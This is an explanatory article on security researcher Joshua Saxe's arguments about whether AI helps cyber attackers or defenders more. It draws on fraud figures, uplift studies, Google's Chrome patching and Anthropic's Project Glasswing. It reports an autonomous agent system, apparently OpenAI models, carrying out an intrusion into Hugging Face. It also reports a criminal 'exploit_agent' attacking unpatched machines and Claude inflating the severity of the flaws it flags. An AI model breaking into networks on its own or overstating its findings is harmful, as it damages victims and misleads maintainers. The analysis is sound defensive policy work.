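# Joshua Saxe on whether AI favors attackers or defenders in cybersecurity

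## Who Joshua Saxe is and the question he addresses

Joshua Saxe is a security researcher who led AI security work at Meta until February 2026 and then co-founded Abundant Security, a startup that builds AI agents for defending computer networks. In essays, talks and interviews, he asks whether better AI helps the people who break into computer systems more than the people who protect them. He thinks AI has helped defenders more so far, and he expects they would win if they could use it everywhere it is useful. But adoption is slow, which could still give attackers the advantage.

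### The offense-defense balance

Researchers use the term "offense-defense balance" for whether a given effort achieves more for those attacking computer systems or for those protecting them. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, describes an example from October 2026 involving two flaws that sat for more than a decade in PHP, the software behind some 70% of websites. Researchers found several worrying bugs there in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could turn them into an attack. In 2026 a group of security researchers called Calif did, with the help of AI. They told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the software, and it released a fix on October 21. The mass hacking of websites that people feared mostly did not happen.

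The two flaws were vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses in software or its configuration that someone can use to break security. Calif built an exploit, the code or method that uses a vulnerability to break in. Until the foundation released its fix, the flaws were also zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed.

If a criminal group had built the exploit first, it could have done the work once and then attacked one website after another. The foundation also had to do its work only once, since a single fix protects every site that installs it. But the foundation can't make millions of site owners update, and once the fix is published, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The exploit keeps working on each site until its owner installs the fix. AI helped only with building the exploit, and it would have helped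 a criminal just as much as it helped Calif. Security people call an AI vulnerability finder a dual-use tool because it helps both attackers and defenders.

Many attacks don't need a software flaw. Social engineering means tricking people, for example with a phishing email, into giving access or money. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on technology and policy, Saxe estimated that it accounts for a plurality of first break-ins to networks, if not a majority. The break-in is an early step in the kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker completes between choosing a target and reaching the goal. A ransomware gang has to get into a network (many buy access from specialists), move through it undetected, get hold of the data, encrypt the hard drives and collect a ransom. An AI system that speeds up one of these steps may change little if another step limits how fast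 the attack can proceed. The quantity to watch is therefore uplift, the extra harm or success an attacker achieves with AI compared with the same attacker without it.

Two more terms are common in debates about releasing AI models. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, so its developer can't control how it is used. A capability threshold is a measured level of model ability at which a developer or government applies restrictions.

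### Who has gained, who is gaining, who would gain

Saxe's statements can look contradictory because they answer different questions. In March 2026 he published an essay titled *Dual-use AI security tools advantage attackers*. A few months later he told ChinaTalk that AI had been more useful for defense than for offense.

Saxe thinks defenders have gained more from AI so far. He said in the interview that software makers have used it to fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, while attackers have mostly stuck to social engineering and to bugs that were already public. He offered this as his "sense" rather than a measurement, and it covers only the period up to the summer of 2026. *AISN #84*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported an unusually high number of serious cyber risks and incidents within a few weeks that autumn, with AI both discovering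 flaws and helping hackers exploit them. Some experts called the month "Black October". But that count includes gains for defense, such as the dangerous PHP flaw that friendly researchers found and the maker fixed, as well as losses from hacks that AI helped carry out.

Saxe was more pessimistic about the present course in March. His essay on dual-use tools argued that it favors attackers, because the most effective AI tools focus on discovering vulnerabilities while purely defensive tools lag behind. By July he was stressing defenders' advantages. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, own far more of the chips that run AI, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Saxe also guessed that defenders have more reason to change how they work, because they are already losing,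 while a skilled and well-funded team of attackers can already get into any organization it likes with traditional techniques.

That guess is weaker than the rest of the list, because an organization can want a tool without having the staff to run it. Saxe told ChinaTalk that a large bank or a company like Google may have hundreds of people working on security, while a regional hospital network may have one IT person and another who has learned some security. The hospital network has the strongest motive to adopt such a tool but the least capacity to run it, and criminals often target organizations of that kind. In the same interview, Saxe thought it reasonable to assume that cybercrime will get a lot worse over the next few years. He suggested that policymakers plan as if three futures were equally likely: nothing changes, things get somewhat worse, or attackers suddenly command armies of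 agents.

His most optimistic claim, made to the same interviewer, is that AI would be "defense-dominant" if defenders could deploy it as fully as the technology allows. A software maker can run every AI bug finder on its code before launch, so an attacker who runs the same tools afterwards finds much less. Inside a network, thousands of AI agents could investigate suspicious events that now wait for a few dozen people. He added that in the real world, the rollout meets bottlenecks and friction.

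Researchers at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, studied the question more systematically than Saxe. They collected the arguments that each part of cyber operations favors offense or defense, and asked how advances in AI would strengthen or weaken those arguments. They concluded that the question has no single answer because attackers and defenders pursue too many different goals in too many ways. Defenders could gain more from AI than attackers, but only if AI reliably does the tasks that now overwhelm defenders, and defenders keep up as new vulnerabilities are discovered faster. CSET called that advantage "far from guaranteed". Saxe is more confident than CSET about where full deployment would lead, but the two mostly agree about the transition.

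Saxe now gives a conditional answer, though he used to decline to give even that. In the abstract of *How should we act to ensure AI cybersecurity safety*, an undated talk from his years at Meta, he wrote that nobody knew whether AI would favor attackers or defenders over the next five years. In July 2026 he stated the condition, "What matters is who adopts the capabilities in what way and how fast". On this view, a model's test scores cannot show which side AI favors, since the same scores are compatible with either side winning.

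### What he knows first-hand, and what he sells

Saxe has spent his career building defensive systems and, later, testing what attackers can do with AI models. At Invincea Labs he was principal investigator on research programs funded by DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency). He later became chief scientist at the security company Sophos. His group there shipped neural-network malware detection to hundreds of millions of devices, according to the biography for his 2026 talk *Lessons Learned in Building Agents for Cyber Defense*.

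He joined Meta in the summer of 2022. His memoir of the period, *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)*, recounts that he first applied large language models to content moderation and then moved to the security organization. He got involved with Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, by reading the Llama team's internal posts and messaging people about starting a security effort. He also founded the team that tested how well frontier models could carry out cyberattacks, and by the end he was Meta's technical lead for AI security. He represented the company in a NATO working group and in private strategy meetings with counterparts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

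So Saxe speaks from experience about what models can do and what it takes to defend a very large network, but like nearly everyone else, he depends on other people's reports for what criminals do with AI. He told ChinaTalk that nobody can directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI and that researchers need statistical models to estimate it. This matters because the claim that attackers have gained little so far is about criminals.

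Saxe left Meta in February 2026, just after a promotion, to start a company. He says he gave up a financial windfall to do so. He founded the company, Abundant Security, with Hyrum Anderson and Gabe Gottlieb. *Abundant Security*, a page on the jobs site of the investor Cowboy Ventures, describes its product as an "Exposure Remediation" platform. The platform's AI agents look for weak points in a customer's systems, check which are real, assign each of those to a responsible person and make sure it gets fixed, whereas older products only list weak points.

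In July Saxe urged the security community to use AI to clear away exposed administrator portals, missing multi-factor authentication and outdated software with known flaws, which is close to a description of the market for his own product. He was already telling audiences to automate defense while he was at Meta, so he does not necessarily hold this view because he sells the product. His other main theme, that disaster is not imminent, is also an odd pitch for a security vendor. In his April 2026 essay *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, he mocked companies that use alarm about a new model to sell their products. His commercial interest bears most on his claim that the speed at which defenders adopt AI decides the outcome, so that claim deserves the most outside checking.

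### How his estimate of AI capability has risen

The AI Saxe described in 2024 is very different from the AI he described in 2026, so his remarks about AI capabilities need dates.

Saxe recalled that when the labs began testing models for cyber capabilities, two years before the ChinaTalk interview, the results were "a joke." He said a model could do perhaps half of the first step of a kill chain.

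On August 13, 2025, Saxe published a note on GPT-5, then OpenAI's new model, and announced in its title a "new incremental capability / exponential adoption regime". He wrote that major releases from 2019 to 2025 had brought technological surprises, and he took GPT-5 as a sign that this period was over. He now expected capability to grow in small steps while use spread quickly.

A set of slides called *The dam on AI security automation will break* comes from roughly the same time. The slides are undated, but they introduce him as an engineer at Meta and give the address of his Substack newsletter, so he made them between about April 2025, when he started the newsletter, and February 2026, when he left Meta. He told his audience that agents that carry out an attack from end to end "don't work that well yet". He expected them to improve because developers had already found a way to improve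 coding agents, which was to build training environments where a model attempts a task, runs the result and learns from whether it worked. To show how much such environments matter, he cited scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, of 20% without them and 85% with them. He thought hardly anyone was building them for cybersecurity yet.

The interview is the last in the series and appears to date from late July or August 2026. In it, Saxe and his interviewer discuss at length an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hendrix (2026) reports in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and that OpenAI acknowledged a few days later that its own models were behind it. Saxe and his interviewer already knew about OpenAI's role when they spoke, and the transcript was online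 by September 2.

By then his estimate had changed completely. He said models could do the full kill chain, though not stealthily, and that stealth might be a year away. He also said they had become "superhuman" at finding bugs, and that anyone who had fallen asleep eighteen months earlier with a perfect understanding of AI and cyber warfare would now get policy entirely wrong. He gave no test scores for these claims, but the Hugging Face case supports his claim about the kill chain, since the company found that an autonomous system of AI agents had driven the intrusion from beginning to end.

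Saxe's August 2025 note holds up poorly against this. By his own later account, models went from a joke to superhuman over eighteen months, a period that began before he wrote the note and ended about a year after it. Small steps can add up, so the two accounts do not flatly contradict each other, but "incremental" would not have prepared a reader for that change. The note's claim about adoption has held up no better for attackers, whose adoption of AI Saxe described as incremental in April 2026. In cyberattack, then, capability jumped while adoption was slow, roughly the reverse of what the note's title announced.

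Saxe also needs a stronger argument for calm than he did in 2024, when weak models were enough to explain why AI had not set off a wave of attacks. He now grants that the models are strong, so his explanation has to rest on what attackers want, what already works for them, and how quickly they change their habits.

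## Why better hacking tools need not mean more attacks

Saxe published his essay *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* on April 9, 2026, two days after the AI company Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The essay opposes the claim that cyberattacks will grow exponentially if AI gets exponentially better at finding vulnerabilities. Saxe thought most commentators on Mythos were making this claim, often without stating it.

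### The argument

Saxe first checks whether three older tools led to more attacks. If capability alone produced attacks, chatbots that pass for human, AI voices and deepfakes should have caused huge increases in social engineering, phone scams and misinformation. He thinks some of this happened, but far less than the more breathless forecasters predicted, even though these tools cost almost nothing and take no special skill. Using a new exploit against a real target takes much more skill and infrastructure than adding AI to a phishing business. If criminals adopted the easy tools only gradually, he sees little reason to expect them to adopt the hard one quickly.

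Saxe explains the slow uptake by assuming that attackers want some outcome, such as a ransom payment, and take the easiest route to it that their social, economic and political setting allows. For most of them, the easy routes are simple phishing, credential stuffing (trying passwords stolen from one site on many others) and flaws that are already public. A gang that regularly gets in with phishing emails therefore has little need for a better tool for finding bugs.

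Saxe does expect attackers to adopt AI, along what he calls a "slow rising exponential". He wants analysts to replace the general forecast with three questions about particular attackers, which his essay leaves open. Which previously unreachable goals will they pursue with frontier models? Which groups would Mythos's skill at vulnerability research unblock, and how much more would those groups do? And since attackers are people, how much will their culture and organizations slow adoption?

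Saxe had noticed a similar lag in a January 2026 essay on the security of AI agents. He wrote that organizations' attack surface, meaning everything an outsider could try to attack, was expanding "at comic pace", but he noted in the title that the attackers "haven't shown up (yet)".

Saxe's comparison with older tools is weaker than his premise about easy routes. He gives no figures for the fraud or misinformation that AI has caused, and the harm could be serious without matching apocalyptic predictions. The premise about easy routes also leaves room for doubt, because AI can change which route is easiest.

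### How much one faster step is worth

An example with invented numbers, not Saxe's, shows what follows from his premise. Suppose a ransomware gang has 20,000 hours of labor a year and each operation takes 1,000 hours, so it completes 20 a year. Finding flaws takes 50 of the 1,000 hours, or 5%. If AI eliminates the time needed for that step, each operation takes 950 hours and the gang completes 21, a gain of about 5%. If AI instead triples the speed of every step, each operation takes 333 hours and the gang completes 60.

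If a step takes a share *s* of the labor and AI makes it *k* times faster, output grows by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*), which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If finding bugs takes 5% of a gang's labor, even an infinitely fast bug finder raises output by only about 5%. A mediocre assistant that helps a little with every step can therefore raise the gang's output more.

The calculation fails for a group that cannot complete any operations because it lacks an exploit. A percentage gain on zero operations is meaningless, but one working exploit could take the group from no break-ins to several.

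The argument also fails if exploits become easier than phishing. Suppose an operation that breaks in through new software flaws would have taken the gang 3,000 hours before AI, and AI cuts that to 400. The gang switches from phishing to exploits and completes 50 operations instead of 20, even though finding flaws was only 5% of its old work.

Cheaper attacks can also make new victims worth attacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this to organizations with weak security, which have spent little on defense because they assumed attackers had too little reason to target them. It predicts that AI will expose them to more attackers, more often, and let attackers develop exploits sooner. In this account, the number of attacks rises even though every attacker still takes the easiest route to a goal, as Saxe assumes.

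There is also an error in the other direction, because tripling the speed of every step triples the gang's output only if labor limits it. The gang may instead run short of victims who will pay, or of ways to launder the money.

### An uplift experiment from 2024

When Saxe worked at Meta, he and his colleagues measured uplift directly. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), they recruited 62 Meta employees to attack practice machines on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no security expertise.

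Each volunteer spent an hour on one challenge with search engines, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with help from Llama 3 405B, at the time Meta's largest open-weight model. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scanning the network to gaining higher privileges on the machine, and how long each phase took.

With the model's help, novices completed 22% more phases and took about 9 minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases but were about 1 minute 44 seconds faster on each. None of the differences in completion was statistically significant. The volunteers' results varied so widely that chance could explain them. No novice finished all the phases of a challenge, with or without the model.

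The experiment could have detected only a large effect. The novices' 22% gain might have been real, and a larger experiment could have shown it. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so some of that gain may have come from practice in the first. On the other hand, some volunteers were rushing because the session had run into their meetings, and some let the model finish long answers because they thought the observers wanted them to.

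In 85 runs reported in the same paper, the Llama models attacked a Windows server on their own. They found open ports and sometimes spotted vulnerabilities, but every attempt to exploit one failed. These results are now old, and we can infer little from them about how a criminal would fare with a model from 2026.

### What attackers have done with stronger models

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and finds Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds exploits for known weaknesses.

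Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was a large advance in finding vulnerabilities. In May, reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations were 262% above their 2025 average, but companies were also spending far more on looking for them. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools.

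Saxe's essay is mainly about vulnerability research. He expected slow adoption partly because exploits are hard to put to use, and a model that writes working exploits removes part of that difficulty. Epoch AI expected that if such models became widely available, software makers and users would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Saxe's argument gives a reason to doubt that the increase would be that big, but it doesn't rule out an increase.

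A month after the essay, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working zero-day exploit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems over the web. The group planned to use it on a mass scale, but the group's own mistakes probably interfered. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker fixed it.

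This case supports both sides. The criminals did want a new exploit, and mass use would make one cheaper per victim than phishing. But they seem to have had trouble deploying it, which Saxe said takes skill and infrastructure. One case also can't show how many others there are. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, described a shift from early experiments toward "industrial-scale application of generative models" by attackers. That is much faster than the incremental adoption Saxe described in April.

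Google's reporting also casts doubt on Saxe's account of which route is easiest for attackers. Paganini (2026), summarizing it in *Google warns artificial intelligence is accelerating cyberattacks and zero-day exploits*, wrote that attackers now target software flaws and cloud services more than they use stolen credentials or phishing. A few months later, Saxe still put social engineering first. The two may be counting different attacks, since Google's reporting partly covers break-ins to cloud environments. Some of the software flaws may also be old, public ones, which Saxe already lists among the easy routes.

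*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads from one machine to others inside a network.

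Most of these attackers used AI to prepare, which fits Saxe's picture of people adding a tool to work they already do. But over the year, tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%, while looking up accounts inside a network, which usually means the attacker has already got in, rose by 8.9%. The share of accounts that Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher grew from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

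Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Anthropic designed the risk score itself. The study measures attackers' use of AI, but without a comparison group of attackers who don't use it, the study doesn't show how much AI helps them. Still, if AI is spreading to more steps of the kill chain, the case to watch in the invented example is the one where every step gets faster.

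By November, Google was describing something close to that. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google found an AI system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. The system studied software updates to learn which flaws developers had just fixed, then built attacks on computers that hadn't installed the fix. It could try those attacks without a person directing each step. The server also held data stolen from victims. Google didn't disclose how many organizations the operator had broken into.

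John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". This supports Saxe's point that attackers have stayed with methods that already worked, but the greater speed and scale are a problem for the conclusion he draws from it. Attackers can use AI to carry out easy methods faster, so the number of attacks can grow without a new kind of exploit.

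It is hard to say how much the damage from attacks has grown. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was "measurably changing" the pace at which people discover and exploit vulnerabilities, but a faster pace of exploitation isn't by itself a measure of how much additional damage victims suffered.

### Fraud losses before and after chatbots

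A reader who commented on Saxe's essay thought the surge in attacks had already come. Losses to internet crime reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, which the reader described as a fairly consistent increase of 20–30% a year.

The yearly totals in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) don't fit that description. The table adds growth rates to those totals, using the $3.5 billion in the FBI's *2019 Internet Crime Report* to calculate the rate for 2020.

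| Year | Reported losses | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | about 20% |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the fastest growth came before criminals had cheap, capable chatbots. The rise to $20.9 billion therefore isn't enough to show that AI caused a surge, but AI may still have added to losses, because growth might have slowed more without it.

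The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that. Even if the entire $893 million was new in 2025, it would explain only about a fifth of that year's increase in losses.

Saxe told ChinaTalk that the FBI's report showed "some small marginal damages" from AI, but the FBI doesn't estimate marginal damage, meaning the extra losses caused by AI. Its figure may be too high as a measure of those losses, since some victims would have fallen for the same scam without AI. It may also be much too low, since the FBI warns that many victims of investment scams don't realize how far AI may be involved.

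The figures are even less informative about hacking. Fraud makes up about 85% of the reported losses. The FBI recorded 16 AI-related ransomware complaints and no losses from them, but a company whose files are encrypted usually can't tell whether AI wrote the malware. The total for all ransomware, $32 million, is also artificially low because it usually leaves out lost business and some victims report no amount. So the reader's objection doesn't refute Saxe, though he also lacks good numbers to support his view.

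### The attackers Saxe does worry about

In the ChinaTalk interview, Saxe partly answered his own question about which attackers AI would unblock. He was unsure how much the best state programs would gain. He estimated that Operation Aurora, in which Chinese hackers broke into Google and other American targets, took perhaps dozens of people, so a labor shortage may not be what holds such programs back.

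Saxe expects more benefit for second- and third-tier states, which lack skilled operators and don't have access to the same vulnerabilities. They could hand the work to agents instead of training people for a decade. The same goes for armed groups with no cyber program. On ChinaTalk, Saxe gave Hezbollah as an example, though he didn't know whether it already had a program. The 5% calculation fails for these blocked groups. Anthropic's data gives this worry some support. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (r = 0.28) with the rest of the risk score, so less skilled attackers could also get substantial help.

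States can also build their own tools from open-weight models. Saxe imagined a government spending $100 million or $1 billion to retrain a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 or GLM 5.3 for hacking. It could let the model practice on simulated or real infrastructure. Saxe recalled that the United States and Israel similarly tested Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, on actual centrifuges. Criminals wouldn't need that much money. Saxe said someone could already run a near-frontier model on a machine in a bedroom, and he thought that within 12 to 18 months a much smaller computer might run a model that automates network attacks fairly well.

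Saxe thinks criminals are slow to adopt AI because they run businesses. He saw no reason for a ransomware gang in Belarus to adopt it faster than the consulting firm Deloitte does. But businesses do adopt useful tools eventually, and he warned that the lack of large damage so far doesn't mean it won't come. His position is hard to test, because slow adoption could explain both a quiet year and a sudden rise in attacks later. A commenter who disputed his essay suspected that attackers face less organizational friction than defenders do, and Saxe offers no measurement that would settle the question.

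Saxe suggested a simple model of cybercrime in which criminals might become three times more productive at breaking into networks, because coding agents have made software engineers perhaps three times more productive. He estimated that cybercrime causes $500 billion to $1 trillion in damage a year and that this grows by roughly 10% a year, but called both figures uncertain. At that rate, damage would triple in 11 to 12 years. If damage rose in proportion to productivity, AI could triple it in the time gangs take to adopt the technology.

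Saxe asked policymakers to treat three futures as equally likely: nothing changes, things get somewhat worse, or attackers get armies of agents. The third could account for most of the average increase in damage, even though it is only one of three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that damage stays level in the first, rises by 30% in the second and triples in the third. The average rise is then 77%, and almost nine-tenths of it comes from the third. Someone can therefore agree with Saxe that a surge probably won't happen and still think that preparing for one should come first.

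Saxe's view of war differs most from the calm view in the April essay. Cyberattacks have so far not had the effects comparable to bombing that some militaries hoped for. Saxe gave the example of a Russian attack on Ukraine's power grid, which cut off a couple of hundred thousand people for about four hours, until operators switched to manual control. He asked what would happen if Russia did that in a hundred places at once during an invasion. One person managing a large fleet of agents might make this possible, and he put "substantial probability mass" on a future in which cyberattacks have strategic effects.

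More agents wouldn't remove the manual controls that ended the blackout, though a hundred simultaneous failures could stretch the crews who operate them. Armed forces would also have to change how they give orders, because a person now often has to approve each target, and a fleet of agents would have to wait. Saxe thought it too early for strong claims about any of this. His interviewer worried that a leader might start a war after hearing an exaggerated pitch for such a weapon, whether or not it worked. Saxe found that reasonable, and joked that if he ran a program at DARPA he would ask for two billion dollars to build one and "sell that really hard".

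## How AI helps defenders and what holds them back

Saxe's case for defense rests on two uses of AI. Software makers can search their own code for flaws and fix them before release, and AI agents can investigate the warnings that a company's security staff have no time for. Much more evidence supports the first use than the second.

Saxe thinks defenders were doing badly before AI arrived. He recalled in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that whenever a company he worked for had testers try to break in, the testers reached their goals "to an alarming degree". He hopes that defenders might eventually field a hundred AI agents for every human security engineer. The agents would fix bugs, spot configuration mistakes, and in time correct them on their own.

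### Searching the code first

Saxe told ChinaTalk that searching the code for flaws before launch gives software makers "a huge strategic advantage". The size of that advantage depends on how many of the flaws the maker finds. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that an attacker could use. If the maker fixes 10 of them, about 99% of what an attacker finds independently will still work. If the maker fixes 900, the attacker has only 100 left to look for, but one may be enough. The maker has to fix nearly all of them before attackers start failing to find any. It helps the maker if both sides use the same tool, since they will tend to find the same flaws. But a better model may find flaws that both sides missed, so the maker has to search again whenever one comes out.

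In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin, who worked on Epoch AI's study of Mythos, describes this change as a move from "sparse" to "dense" discovery. Chauvin expects AI that finds zero-days to favor defense eventually, but expects a bumpy 2026 and 2027 because fixes reach users slowly. Chauvin also thinks AI that builds exploits mostly favors attackers.

Saxe's main example was a blog post from a Google team. He recalled that the team had fixed "thousands and thousands" of bugs in what he thought was the Chrome browser. He probably meant Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), which says Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* put the total for 2026 at more than 1,800 by late July.

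Google built a system of agents around its Gemini model and later made it work with other models. The agents can consult Chrome's entire edit history and its past vulnerabilities, and they search the code repeatedly because a model may find different bugs each time. Other agents throw out duplicate reports, reproduce the bugs, propose fixes and write tests. A developer then reviews the fixes. One bug the system found had been in Chrome for more than 13 years.

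A bug that old reached users long ago, so fixing it isn't an example of the pre-release search Saxe describes. For new code, Google says its AI tools check changes every 24 hours and in May stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before release, including a critical one. That is far fewer than 1,072, but these vulnerabilities never reached users. Saxe's impression was that Google had fixed the 1,072 bugs before attackers could exploit them, but Google doesn't say how many of them attackers already knew about.

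A fix also has to reach people's computers, and because Chrome's code is public, attackers can start studying the fix before the update is out. Google says it takes one to two days to assess a bug, fix it, test the fix and release it. The update then takes effect only after the user restarts the browser, and that delay can be longer than all the other steps combined. Google is working on a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs, so that updates no longer depend on users restarting it.

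### From a reported flaw to a fix

Chrome is an easy case because Google controls the code, pays the engineers who fix it and delivers updates automatically. But volunteers maintain much open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic searches that software for vulnerabilities as part of Project Glasswing, the program that gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results, shown below as of November 2, 2026.

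| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |
| Users installed the fix | no figure |

The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, or less than 2% of the candidates. Anthropic warns that a released fix may not be widely installed, so the table can't show how many people are safer.

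The share was similar in May, when maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons why the share was so low. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers customarily get before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had released without an announcement. And maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By November the 90-day period explained less of the low share, though Anthropic had kept sending new reports.

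VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. That count comes from a public ledger in which Anthropic lists individual flaws, and it doesn't match Anthropic's dashboard, where the total rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period.

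Even the dashboard's figures work out to only about 25 fixes a week. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the other 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is smaller because some of the reports are wrong. The maintainers of the code library curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

Claude also overrates how serious the flaws are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

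VulnCheck attributes 442 entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of attackers exploiting only two of them, though some attacks go unnoticed. The low count fits Saxe's view that most attackers don't need new flaws.

Companies fix their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its launch. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026) wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that those flaws "will never again be available to attackers", which is true for everyone who has installed the update.

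Slow repairs to open-source software affect these companies too. Chrome and its related projects rely on more than 2,300 pieces of outside software, so even Google depends on other people's fixes. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects attackers to target open-source software most, because flaws are easier to find when the source code is available. If he's right, attackers will focus on the software that seems to get fixed most slowly.

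Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on November 16, has since cut maintainers' disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for all others. A shorter window makes sense if attackers with AI would soon find the same flaws anyway. But if a maintainer can't keep up, users may be left running software whose flaws are public and unfixed.

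### Investigating every alert

Better code doesn't stop an employee from typing a password into a fake website, but AI agents watching the network could catch an intruder who uses that password.

Large companies run detectors that flag suspicious events, and someone then has to check whether each event is part of a real break-in. In his ChinaTalk interview, Saxe suggested giving this work to AI agents, because even the largest companies have too few people to do it.

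Suppose a network produces 10,000 alerts a day, five of them caused by intruders, and the staff can investigate 1,000. If they choose at random, they will catch one intrusion every two days on average. Now suppose AI agents investigate all 10,000, recognize 90% of the real intrusions and wrongly flag 2% of the harmless events. The staff receive about 200 false alarms and four or five real ones, and can check them all. If the agents wrongly flag 20% of the harmless events instead, the staff receive about 2,000 false alarms and can check only half of their alerts. Adding more agents wouldn't fix this, but making them more accurate would.

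Saxe gave ChinaTalk no figures on how well this works. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. That is one case of payment fraud, reported by the company that makes the model, and it is little evidence of how well agents catch intruders in a large network.

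Agents also need a record of what happens on a company's machines. Without one, even ten thousand agents will have nothing to read. In July Saxe listed broken logging among the common weaknesses that let attackers into networks, along with accounts that have too many privileges and networks with no internal barriers.

### What stands in the way

Saxe said on ChinaTalk that AI would be "defense-dominant" once fully deployed. Defenders would then benefit fully from seeing code early and seeing everything that happens on their own networks, which attackers normally can't do. He called the idea of pressing a button to fix all code a caricature, because the work can't happen very quickly.

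He had described some of the obstacles in his slides, *The dam on AI security automation will break*, while he was at Meta. One was that security engineers often couldn't tell whether a change had made an AI agent better or worse. Saxe described three stages of progress:

- **Crawl:** Engineers adjust an agent until it handles a few examples, then release it "based on vibes".
- **Walk:** They build tests large enough to show which version works better. His example was AIxCC, a DARPA competition for AI systems that find and fix software flaws.
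- **Run:** They keep collecting fresh, labeled data from real operations and compare versions in live use.

Saxe's model for this was ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs that he credits with solving computer vision. According to his slides, 49,000 people helped label it, and it cost roughly $500,000 to $800,000. Security data is harder to collect because companies keep much of it private. He therefore favored training environments, which need much less data from experts.

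Part of this diagnosis is now out of date. Saxe argued that prompting general-purpose models wouldn't be enough and that defenders would need their own models. But Google and Anthropic have since used general-purpose models to find thousands of flaws.

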